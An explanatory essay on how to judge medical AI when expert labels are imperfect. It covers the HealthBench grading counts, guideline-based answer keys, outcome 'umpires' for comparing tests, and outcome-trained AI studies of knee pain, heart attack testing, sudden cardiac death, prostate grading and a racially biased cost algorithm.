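If a panel is 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and an AI's mistakes are independent of the panel's, then an AI that agrees with the panel 86% of the time is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives an AI that copies the panel an impossible accuracy of 112.5%, because its mistakes are the panel's own and not independent. An AI that learned from experts' labels may well share some of the experts' mistakes, so assuming independence is risky in the cases where people most want to assume it. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, also found that researchers often have no good estimate of the reference standard's accuracy.

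Mistakes that an AI shares with its reference standard can also hide bias. If doctors tend to miss a disease in one group of patients, an AI that detects it there will look inaccurate when graded against their diagnoses. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that an AI can look accurate because it reproduces such bias. Software is often graded against expert labels. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* covers 318 studies that used an expert panel as the reference standard, and 97 of them tested software such as AI.

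### What the HealthBench counts can show

*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) applies this argument to HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI published in 2025 to test language models. Clinicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. To check GPT-4.1's grading, clinicians made 60,896 such decisions themselves. OpenAI's researchers concluded that GPT-4.1 had reached "clinician-level agreement". But the data contain only opinions, and 91% of the clinicians' decisions are about cases that only two clinicians judged.

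Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases where the criterion was that the answer contained no factual errors. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged each case, and "yes" means the judge found no errors.

| | Both clinicians: yes | Clinicians split | Both clinicians: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three gave the same answer in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 cases, and we assume they were right. In the other 1,725 cases, at least one clinician disagreed with GPT-4.1.

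Suppose first that GPT-4.1 was wrong in all 1,725 cases that were not unanimous. Its accuracy is then 3,380 out of 5,105, or 66.2%. The clinicians made two judgments per case, or 10,210 in total. Both were right in the 3,380 unanimous cases and in the 467 where they both disagreed with GPT-4.1, and one was right in each of the 1,258 cases where they split. They therefore made 6,760 + 934 + 1,258 = 8,952 correct judgments, or 87.7% (Kaul and Khurshid give 87.6%).

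If GPT-4.1 was right in all 1,725, its accuracy is 100%. The 934 judgments in which the clinicians jointly opposed it then count as errors, which leaves the clinicians with 8,018 correct judgments, or 78.5%. The same table is therefore consistent with GPT-4.1 being far worse than the clinicians and with it making no mistakes at all.

Neither extreme is likely, and Kaul and Khurshid don't present them as estimates. A more informative middle case assumes that two clinicians are always right when they agree. GPT-4.1 can then match their average accuracy only by being right in 1,096 of the 1,258 split cases, or 87%. We can't tell from the table whether it was, because the two clinicians disagreed in each of those cases.

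High raw agreement can also mean little. GPT-4.1 agreed with a clinician's judgment 78.5% of the time, more often than the two clinicians agreed with each other (75.4%). But a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the clinicians 78.8% of the time. HealthBench reports a different score from raw agreement, but no score calculated from these counts can establish who was right.

### Guidelines and drug information as the answer key

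Kaul and Khurshid argue more broadly that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes in both training and evaluation. They examined 789 evaluations of language models that were nominally about treatment, drawn from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations. In 702 of the 789, the answer key came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that drew on what had happened to real patients.

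One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples shows how a reasonable answer can be marked wrong when it is checked against an official document. A 28-year-old woman had been hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas. Her doctors found a variant in the gene that causes cystic fibrosis, gave her the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor, and the pancreatitis went away. Kaul and Khurshid turned the published case into a multiple-choice question. They asked Google's Gemini to check the possible answers against the drug's official product information, using the automatic checks from an existing benchmark, RxQA.

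Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty" instead. It still answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, so it had not simply started calling the drug effective in every case. The fault lay in the product information, which exists to limit what manufacturers may claim in their marketing. It doesn't discuss uses that regulators have not approved, although doctors prescribe many drugs for such uses.

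One patient's recovery is weak evidence that a drug works. Pharmacists also check RxQA's questions, so they might have caught this error. But the drug was called "ineffective" because it had no approved use, which isn't evidence that a drug fails.

Asking clinicians instead of consulting documents may not help much. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, uses 1,135 grading criteria from clinicians. Of the criteria that concerned clinical facts or decisions, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Yet doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians who grade answers in the abstract rely on official documents instead of their own experience. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two percentages measure different things and doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because their knowledge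 is out of date.

### Letting a fair umpire decide

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed a way to judge a new test without a perfect reference standard. They would look at the consequences of relying on each test instead of trying to estimate its accuracy, and they set out three principles:

- The most useful cases are those in which the current test and the new one disagree.
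- A fair umpire should settle the disagreements. This is a further measure that can distinguish people with the disease from people without it, and that favors neither test. It doesn't have to be perfect.
- The umpire can be a consequence of the disease, such as the patient's prognosis or response to treatment. It can also be a cause of the disease or the result of another test.

Heart attacks can be used to judge between two tests for heart disease, even though they are an imperfect sign of it, because researchers compare groups of patients. Some people with heart disease never have a heart attack, and some people without it die suddenly, so one patient's outcome proves little about which test was right. But if one test is usually right when the two disagree, people flagged only by that test should have heart attacks more often than people flagged only by the other.

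Suppose 10,000 patients have both tests, and neither result affects their treatment. The researchers then count heart attacks over the next few years.

| New test | Current test | Patients | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Positive | Negative | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Negative | Positive | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Negative | Negative | 8,900 | 445 | 5% |

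The heart attacks suggest that the new test was more accurate where the two tests disagreed. The 200 patients flagged only by the new test had heart attacks almost as often as those flagged by both tests, and the 100 flagged only by the current test had them almost as rarely as those cleared by both. Using the current test as the reference standard would count all 300 disagreements as errors by the new test.

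A rough calculation turns these rates into numbers of correct results. Assume that the tests are right when they agree, so that 30% of people with the disease have a heart attack and 5% of people without it do. The proportion of a disputed group that has the disease is then

(rate in the group − 5%) ÷ (30% − 5%).

This gives 80% of the 200 patients and 4% of the 100. The new test was therefore right about 160 patients in the first group and 96 in the second, or 256 of the 300 disagreements.

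A higher rate in the first group does not by itself show that the new test is more accurate. If 12% of the 200 patients had had heart attacks, that would still be twice the rate among the 100. But by the same formula, only 56 of the 200 would have the disease, and the new test would be right in 152 of the 300 disagreements, about half. A hospital would then have to decide whether finding 56 more cases was worth 144 more false alarms.

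The calculation also assumes that a case found by one test is as dangerous as a case found by both. If the cases that only the new test finds are milder, they lead to fewer heart attacks, and the calculation underestimates how often the new test is right. This error matters little to patients, because mild cases are less important to find.

Researchers shouldn't estimate a new test's sensitivity and specificity by retesting only the disputed cases. In this method, called discrepancy analysis, they give a third test only to patients for whom the new test and the reference standard disagree, then recalculate the new test's accuracy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against it because the estimates are biased. The third test can only turn the new test's apparent errors into successes, and it never uncovers mistakes that the first two tests share. Researchers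 can still use the disputed cases to compare which test is right more often, since shared mistakes count equally against both.

### Two uses of an umpire

Dying heart muscle releases several substances into the blood. Doctors long relied on one of these, CK-MB, before they adopted troponin, the protein in the Scottish trial described earlier. Newby, Roe and colleagues (2006), in *Frequency and Clinical Implications of Discordant Creatine Kinase-MB and Troponin Measurements*, studied hospital patients who had both tests for a suspected heart attack. According to Sim, Lieu and Andre (2008), in *Biomarkers and Bioassays for Cardiovascular Diseases*, the tests disagreed for 28% of these patients, with only troponin raised in 18% and only CK-MB in 10%.

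Of the patients with only troponin raised, 4.5% died, compared with 2.7% of those with neither troponin nor CK-MB raised. Sim and colleagues call this a trend, so it is not a firm finding, but they cite a similar result from a second registry of more than 10,000 patients. Clinical Cardiology Alert (2006) summarizes the study as showing that a rise in CK-MB alone has limited value for predicting patients' outcomes. This may be because skeletal muscle also releases CK-MB.

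Sim and colleagues describe the second group as "false-positive CK-MB, as defined by normal troponin values". That definition makes troponin the reference standard, so every disagreement counts as a CK-MB error, regardless of what happened to the patients. The death rates are better evidence, because they don't depend on either test's definition of a heart attack.

The umpire between two tests can also be something that happened before testing. Many people carry tuberculosis bacteria without being ill, and aidsmap, an HIV news service, notes that there is no agreed reference standard for judging ELISPOT, a newer blood test for the infection. The older test, a skin injection, can give a false positive in people who have had the BCG vaccine. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, so the better test's results should correspond more closely to how long each person shared a room with an infectious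 patient. An advantage of using past exposure is that neither the test result nor later treatment can change it.

Tuberculosis tests can also be judged by how well they predict who later becomes ill, and the older skin test compares more favourably by this standard. The NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* describes a study of progression to active tuberculosis. The skin test predicted progression about as well as two common blood tests, provided that its threshold for a positive result took account of BCG vaccination. A lower threshold identified more of the people who became ill, but also flagged many who did not. A blood test that detects infection more accurately may therefore be no better for deciding whom to treat.

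### When the umpire is unfair

Prognosis is not a fair way to judge between two tests if doctors treated patients according to one of them. Suppose that, among the same 300 disputed patients, the current test is right about all 100 people whom it alone flagged. Without treatment, 30 of them would have a heart attack. Doctors trust the current test and treat all 100, so only ten have one.

Suppose also that 80 of the 200 people whom only the new test flagged have the disease. Nobody treats any of the 200, and 24 of the 80 with the disease and six of the other 120 have a heart attack. The heart attack rate is then 15% among people flagged only by the new test and 10% among those flagged only by the current test. The new test looks better, although the current one was right in 220 of the 300 disagreements. A more effective treatment would make the comparison more misleading.

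Treatment probably doesn't explain the troponin result. Sim and colleagues report that differences in therapy could not account for the differences in deaths. If doctors had treated patients with raised troponin more intensively, effective treatment would have lowered the death rate in that group and made troponin look like a worse predictor of death.

A more serious problem is that other dangerous illnesses can raise troponin, including kidney disease, heart failure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with only troponin raised might have died more often because they were sicker in general, even if they had not had a heart attack. Their deaths would then make troponin look better at detecting heart attacks than it is. Response to treatment would be a better way to judge the tests, since a heart-attack drug should help most in patients who really had a heart attack.

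The safest way to keep a new test's result from influencing the outcomes used to judge it is to hide the result until those outcomes are known. The first phase of the Scottish troponin trial did this for the more sensitive version of the test. Patients flagged only by that version fared much worse than patients flagged by neither, but showing doctors the result brought no clear benefit in the first year to the patients only it flagged. The more sensitive version therefore looked better when judged by prognosis, but not clearly better when judged by response to treatment. When hiding the result isn't possible, researchers can choose at random which test guides the treatment, as in a discordance trial.

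An umpire can also be unfair because it tends to make the same mistakes as one of the methods being compared. If an AI and a cardiologist disagree about an ECG, a second cardiologist is a poor umpire, because cardiologists learn from the same textbooks and may make the same mistakes. Checking whether the patient later has a stroke avoids this problem.

### How one standard replaces another

Medicine has changed its reference standards many times. In blood tests for heart attacks, doctors replaced an enzyme called AST with creatine kinase, then with its heart-related form, CK-MB, and then with troponin. But there is still no formal guidance on when to change a reference standard. For *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new one.

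White and colleagues draw four steps from those studies. Researchers first define the standard's purpose, such as clinical care or research. They then show that the current standard is imperfect, compare the candidates to replace it, and decide whether adopting the new one would improve patients' care. The last step is the hardest, because a new standard changes who counts as ill, and the newly diagnosed patients may not respond to treatment as the others do.

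Six of the 13 studies established a standard for a particular disease, and five of those used a composite, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. For example, a patient might count as infected if any two of three tests are positive. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise leaving the new test out of the rule, since otherwise its result would partly determine the standard it is judged against.

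Another approach, latent class analysis, treats each patient's true disease status as unobserved and estimates every test's accuracy from the pattern of results. The estimates depend on an assumption about how often the tests make the same mistakes. Different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give different accuracies, which is the same problem as with the HealthBench table. Composites and latent class models are useful when outcomes would take decades to appear, but they can't expose a mistake that all the tests share, which a patient's later illness sometimes reveals.

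### The case for expert judgment

Kaul and Khurshid accept that human opinion is the final authority on whether an AI is empathetic, respects social norms and behaves ethically. If patients find an AI's tone cold, no later outcome could show that it was warm. Experts are also useful when there is a fact to discover, because their majority judgment usually has a lower average error than a single clinician's.

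Kaul and Khurshid also address the objection that medical AI must agree with guidelines and clinical consensus if people are going to use it. They reply that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and controversy, which AI should help resolve instead of passing on. They want AI to eventually help write guidelines, not just read and cite them.

One example shows how strict adherence to guidelines can lead to poor treatment advice. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the legs swell. She was also taking furosemide to reduce the swelling, which was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor recognized the chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, and both the heart condition and the swelling improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs, although the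 case description mentioned that she already had trouble taking her medicines.

One case chosen to make a point doesn't show how often guidelines mislead an AI. Kaul and Khurshid's reply also concerns the long term more than the decision a hospital faces today. When an AI departs from a guideline, the doctor using it can't tell whether the departure corrects an oversight in the guideline or is a mistake. Until there is evidence about such departures, requiring the AI to follow guidelines is a sensible precaution. But this requirement is a poor measure of progress, because an AI that improved on the guidelines would fail it.

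To measure that kind of progress, Kaul and Khurshid propose asking AI systems to predict the results of completed randomized trials. A trial's result doesn't depend on what the guideline's writers believed, so it could help show whether the guideline or the AI is right when they disagree. The AI must not have seen the result during training, which is hard to ensure when later articles and guidelines repeat the trial's findings. Trials also have flaws, such as patients who drop out, and they usually measure a treatment's average effect. An AI could predict that average correctly and still choose the wrong treatment for a particular patient.

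## What has AI learned from patient outcomes that experts had missed?

AI trained on patients' outcomes has found signs of pain in knee X-rays that radiologists' grades leave out. It has also identified emergency patients whom doctors should probably have tested for a heart attack. In ordinary ECGs, it has found a previously unknown warning sign of sudden death. In all these studies, the AI predicted patients' outcomes better than the experts' usual measure did. None of the studies showed that patients fare better when doctors use the AI.

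### Training on outcomes instead of labels

Most medical AI learns from experts' readings. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, object that an AI trained this way only automates human judgment, including its errors and biases. They want AI to learn "from nature, not humans", which takes four steps:

1. Researchers link raw data, such as an X-ray image or an ECG waveform, to something that later happened to the patient or that the patient reported, such as death or pain.
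2. They train a network to predict that outcome from the raw data. After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts the network to bring its guesses closer to the real outcomes.
3. They test the network on patients it has never seen. All of one patient's images must be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the network could recognize a knee from its training.
4. They check whether the network predicts the outcome better than the experts' measure does in these new patients.

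The last step tests whether the AI or the experts' measure better predicts the outcome. The AI has an advantage because it was trained on that outcome, while the experts' measure may have been designed for something else. A careful study therefore also adjusts the experts' measure to predict the outcome as well as possible.

Raw data are useful because most of a medical record reflects doctors' decisions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. Using only basic patient information and the first day's charges, a model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records. A doctor who orders an unusual test is probably already worried, and a model can score well by detecting that worry. An X-ray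 or ECG contains much less of the doctor's opinion, although somebody still had to decide to order it.

The four studies below differ in how closely they follow this method.

| Subject | Data given to the AI | Outcome | Experts' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain | X-rays | Pain reported by patients | Radiologists' grade of joint damage |
| Heart attack testing | Hospital records | Treatment after a test, and later heart problems or death | Doctors' decisions to test |
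| Sudden cardiac death | ECGs | Cause of death on the death certificate | Ultrasound of the heart's pumping |
| Prostate cancer | Tissue slides | Death from prostate cancer | Pathologists' grade |

Obermeyer, a physician, and Mullainathan, an economist, worked on the first three, so those studies are not independent of one another.

### Knee pain

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on the damage visible on an X-ray. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a great deal. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could lie outside the knee, in stress for example. The scale might also miss painful damage in other people because researchers developed it decades ago in white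 British populations.

In 2021 a team that included Mullainathan and Obermeyer published a test of these explanations. They used X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had also filled in a questionnaire that gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295.

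The network did not learn from pain alone. Training minimized the quantity

(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + *λ* Σ (*C*ⱼ − *Ĉ*ⱼ)²,

where *Y* is the patient's pain score, *Ŷ* is the network's prediction of it, and the *C*ⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The number *λ* sets how much those features count. Predicting them steered the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Experts' labels therefore helped to train it, although the researchers chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

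They then measured how much more pain Black patients reported than other patients with equally severe osteoarthritis, judging severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the AI's score.

| Severity measure held equal | Extra pain among Black patients | Share of the gap accounted for (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3% to 16%) |
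| AI's score | 6.1 points | 43% (33% to 56%) |

The AI's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. It can account for much more of the racial gap because that gap is a small part of the variation, about 6% by the study's figures. Most of the variation is between patients of the same race, and neither measure explains it well.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each of the grade's five levels the pain prediction that best fit the training data. The AI still predicted pain better, even when they reduced its score to five levels. It also did better than the grade within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognize a patient's race. Among patients who began with the same amount of pain, those with worse AI scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

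The AI accounted for more of the racial gap when its training data included Black patients. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the data, the AI accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it averaged 4.9 times as much.

These results are good evidence that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the AI was using, so radiologists can't yet look for them. They also tested the AI only on patients from the research project that supplied its training data.

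The study did not test whether using the AI's score would lead to better treatment. Patients with high grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. If surgeons used the AI's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would double from 11% to 22%. That would help only if the newly eligible patients benefited from surgery. Patients with severe pain and a high AI score can still gain little from an operation, and no trial had shown that the benefit depends on how a knee looks on an X-ray.

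### Heart attack testing

Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a newly blocked artery in the heart. The definitive test, cardiac catheterization, involves passing an instrument into the arteries and injecting dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage an artery or the kidneys. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. They trained an AI to predict, from 16,405 pieces of information available when patients arrived, whether a test would lead to treatment with a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. They then used its predictions to pick out groups of patients and looked at what had happened to them, rather than assuming that the AI was right when it disagreed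 with a doctor.

Among tested patients whom the AI rated in the lowest tenth for risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which US health economists would usually consider good value, but in the lowest-risk fifth it cost about $1.35 million. If a year of life is valued at $150,000, the hospital could have identified 62% of its tests in advance as poor value. That percentage depends on assumptions about costs and how much treatment helps.

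The AI's predictions were harder to judge for untested patients. They implied 2,738 blockages among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, ten times as many as testing had found in the whole evaluation group. That number is implausibly high, and the AI probably overestimated the risk because it lacked reassuring signs that doctors had seen. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

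Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked these patients' health over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% died or had a heart attack or dangerous heart rhythm. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. The highest-risk group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, or fewer than 100 visits in the evaluation data. But the next-highest-risk group was five times as large, and 6.8% of those patients had one of these events.

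Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in some of these patients. If they had recognized the danger but decided that a patient was too frail to treat, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps to guide other care. The researchers sorted untested patients into four bands of predicted risk and found that 27% of those in the highest band had no ECG. Of the patients without an ECG in that band, 4.3% had a heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm, or died, within 30 days.

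The researchers also examined why doctors made mistakes. The statistical model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted actual blockages used 224. Doctors mostly gave sensible weight to the factors they used, but they neglected many small clues that were informative in combination. They also relied too much on chest pain, the classic symptom. Patients who had it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than patients with the same predicted risk who didn't.

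Some shifts of emergency staff test more patients than others, and which shift a patient gets is largely chance. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation to find out whether more testing would have helped. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average. But the researchers estimated that moving the highest-risk patients to the highest-testing shifts would lower their death rate over the next year by 2.5 percentage points, or 32%.

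That estimate is probably too high. By the study's figures, it means about one death prevented for every dozen extra tests. If half of those tests found a blockage and treatment cut the risk of death by 25%, the figure the researchers used to value testing, the estimate implies that about two-thirds of the treated patients would have died within a year without treatment, but the death rate in the whole high-risk group was only 7.7%. Chance may have exaggerated the effect, or shifts that tested more may also have given better care in other ways.

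The amount of under-testing is also uncertain. In the 2021 version of the paper, the number of patients who should have been tested but were not equalled 61% of the number tested. In their later slides, Obermeyer and Mullainathan recommended adding only 16%. They also found both over-testing and under-testing in national data on Medicare patients, where 53% of tests were poor value and the missed patients equalled at least 18% of those tested.

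The study makes a strong case that doctors were testing many of the wrong people. The evidence from shifts also suggests that testing high-risk patients saves lives, which goes beyond what the knee study could show. But no doctor in the study saw the AI's predictions. Doctors who did might ignore them, or skip testing a patient whom the AI wrongly rated as safe. In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe plans for a large randomized trial of the tool in a hospital system. They also disclose that they co-founded Dandelion Health, which provides health data to AI developers.

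### Sudden cardiac death

About 300,000 Americans a year die suddenly when their heart's rhythm fails. An implanted defibrillator can detect the failure and shock the heart back to normal, but doctors struggle to work out who needs one. They rely mainly on the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the scan. Obermeyer (2025) told Congress in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* that two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire.

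Obermeyer and four co-authors describe a possible alternative in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning* (*Nature*, June 2026). They linked more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients to death certificates and trained a standard type of network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the AI flagged about 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and they died suddenly at a rate of 7% a year, compared with 4.6% for patients with a low ejection fraction. More than 86% of the flagged patients did not have a low ejection fraction on record.

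That last figure does not mean that the ultrasound scan failed in 86% of cases, because it could not detect the risk in patients who had no ejection fraction on record. In the version of the study that *Nature*'s referees saw, those patients accounted for 78% of the ECGs and more than half of the ECGs that the AI flagged. For them, the AI's advantage was that it could use a cheap test they had already had.

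The AI also missed most of the sudden deaths. In the referees' version, it flagged 20% of the people who died suddenly, compared with 18% for a low ejection fraction. The two methods mostly flagged different people, so doctors could find more of those at risk by using both.

#### A new sign in the ECG

To find out which features the AI was using, the researchers built a second network that altered a real low-risk ECG step by step until the first network rated it as high-risk. Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed, but one was new. In a view of the heart called lead aVL, the end of the main upward spike, called the R wave, became slurred. Patient Care Online (2026) describes this as a pattern in the last part of the R wave.

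The slurring on the ECG may mean that the electrical signal breaks up as it passes through scarred heart muscle. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring, but nobody has confirmed the link with biopsies. Even if this explanation is wrong, other researchers can measure the slurring in their own patients and check whether it predicts sudden death.

To test how much of the AI's performance came from lead aVL, the researchers trained a separate network on each of the 12 leads. The aVL network had an AUROC of 0.79, the other single-lead networks scored between 0.78 and 0.82, and the full model scored 0.84. Simple measurements of the slurring in aVL scored only about 0.58. The visible slurring is therefore a small part of what the AI uses, and a cardiologist who learned to spot it would not match the AI.

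Another question was whether the slurring was just a by-product of a known abnormality, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity. Obermeyer replied that the slurring added information of its own, about as much as the shift did.

#### Other objections from the referees

The referees were enthusiastic about the study but doubted that its tests in other countries were comparable. The US data recorded dangerous heart rhythms instead of sudden deaths, and the Taiwanese data came from selected emergency patients. One referee suggested moving these results to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers added warnings but kept the results in the main text. They argued that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so an AI that predicts several versions of it is more convincing. That argument is fair, but the US results still don't show how many sudden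 deaths the AI would predict in an American hospital.

The researchers had originally flagged the riskiest 1.8% of patients in each country. A referee pointed out that a hospital can't do this without knowing how risk is distributed among its patients, so the researchers switched to a fixed threshold of about 4% predicted risk. At that threshold the AI flagged 23% of the American ECGs, and 11% of those were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year. That is a high risk, but few hospitals could offer further heart tests to almost a quarter of their ECG patients. Most would probably need a higher threshold.

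At the referees' request, the researchers also reported measures better suited to rare events than AUROC. Only 6.1% of the AI's alarms in Sweden were followed by a sudden death within the year, but that is high for this kind of prediction. Control patients in earlier defibrillator trials typically died suddenly at about 5% a year.

The researchers did not release the trained model, although a referee had asked them to because others can't easily reproduce the results without it. Obermeyer said the team would prefer to share it but was unsure how European privacy law would apply.

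In the version the referees reviewed, the flagged group was 1.8% with a death rate of 6.1%, compared with 2.2% and 7% in the published paper. The researchers had kept 40% of the Swedish data sealed. They told the journal they would retrain the AI on the other 60%, freeze it and then test it on the sealed data, which may explain the change. Keeping data sealed is a good safeguard because repeated testing on the same patients can make a model look better than it is.

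#### Would a defibrillator help these patients?

The researchers tried to use their records to estimate the benefit of defibrillators. Some of the patients the AI rated as high-risk already had a defibrillator, and in the first version of the study, these patients' overall death rate appeared to be about 60% lower than expected. But a referee noticed that in part of the same analysis, defibrillators seemed to increase sudden deaths. Obermeyer explained that doctors give the devices to patients they already believe to be in danger, so these patients die suddenly more often even if the device works.

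In the researchers' favour, the same method gave roughly the right answer for patients with a low ejection fraction, in whom randomized trials have measured the benefit. But it could still fail in other patients, whom doctors choose for different reasons. The researchers added a clearer warning about this.

A randomized trial could settle the question. Suppose researchers offered defibrillators to a random half of the patients whom the AI flagged, and the devices cut sudden deaths within a year from 7% to 3.5%. The trial would need about 640 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The AI flagged 2.2% of people, so the researchers would have to screen about 58,000, which is feasible because the ECGs already exist. A trial that could detect a fall in deaths from all causes would be a better test, because implanting a defibrillator also carries risks, but it would need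 many more patients.

Obermeyer told Congress in December 2025 that Providence, a large US health system, was starting to test the AI. He also acknowledged that only a randomized trial can show how an AI tool affects patients' health. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors used such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. For now, Obermeyer suggests using a high-risk result only as a reason for further tests.

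### Prostate cancer grading

An AI can also outperform experts by applying their own rules more consistently. Pathologists use the Gleason system to grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the glands look under a microscope. The grade helps predict whether the cancer will kill the patient, but two pathologists often give the same slide different grades.

In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) compared how well grades from an AI and from pathologists predicted death from prostate cancer. They used tissue from 2,807 men who had their prostates removed at one European hospital and were followed for a median of 13 years. The original reports included a pathologist's grade for 1,517 of the men.

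The researchers compared the two with the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for when patients die. It is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one rated as riskier dies of the cancer first. The AI scored 0.87 and the pathologists 0.79. Part of that lead came from the AI's finer scale, since the pathologists had only five grade groups. When the researchers sorted the AI's scores into similar groups, it scored 0.85. Its lead was then 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), so the AI was probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

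Unlike the knee and ECG networks, this AI learned to recognize Gleason patterns from pathologists' labels. Its grades could still be better than those in the original reports because it applied the same criteria to every slide and measured how much of the tumour each pattern covered. The men's deaths suggest that many of the grades the AI changed were improvements.

Nobody used the AI's grades to treat these men, who had already had surgery. Better grades might help doctors decide who needs radiotherapy after surgery, but only if the men whose grades change also respond to it. The grade matters even more before surgery, when a man with a small biopsy sample has to choose between an operation and monitoring, but the study did not test the AI on that decision.

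## When do outcome labels mislead?

Outcome labels mislead when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters, or when it reflects who sought care and how doctors treated them. Even when the outcome is the right one to predict, an accurate AI can lead to worse care, because a patient's risk doesn't show how much treatment would help. Testing the AI on more records from the same hospitals won't reveal these faults, because the new records share them.

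### Health costs in place of health

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so many systems use an algorithm to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such algorithms assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial one. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

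The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest reasons including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors, all of which can keep people from getting care.

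A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the hospital's cutoff for automatically putting patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

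To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
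| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did reasonably well at finding patients with high costs and many illnesses, so a developer could have defended any of the three labels. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. Doctors, who made many of the enrolment decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

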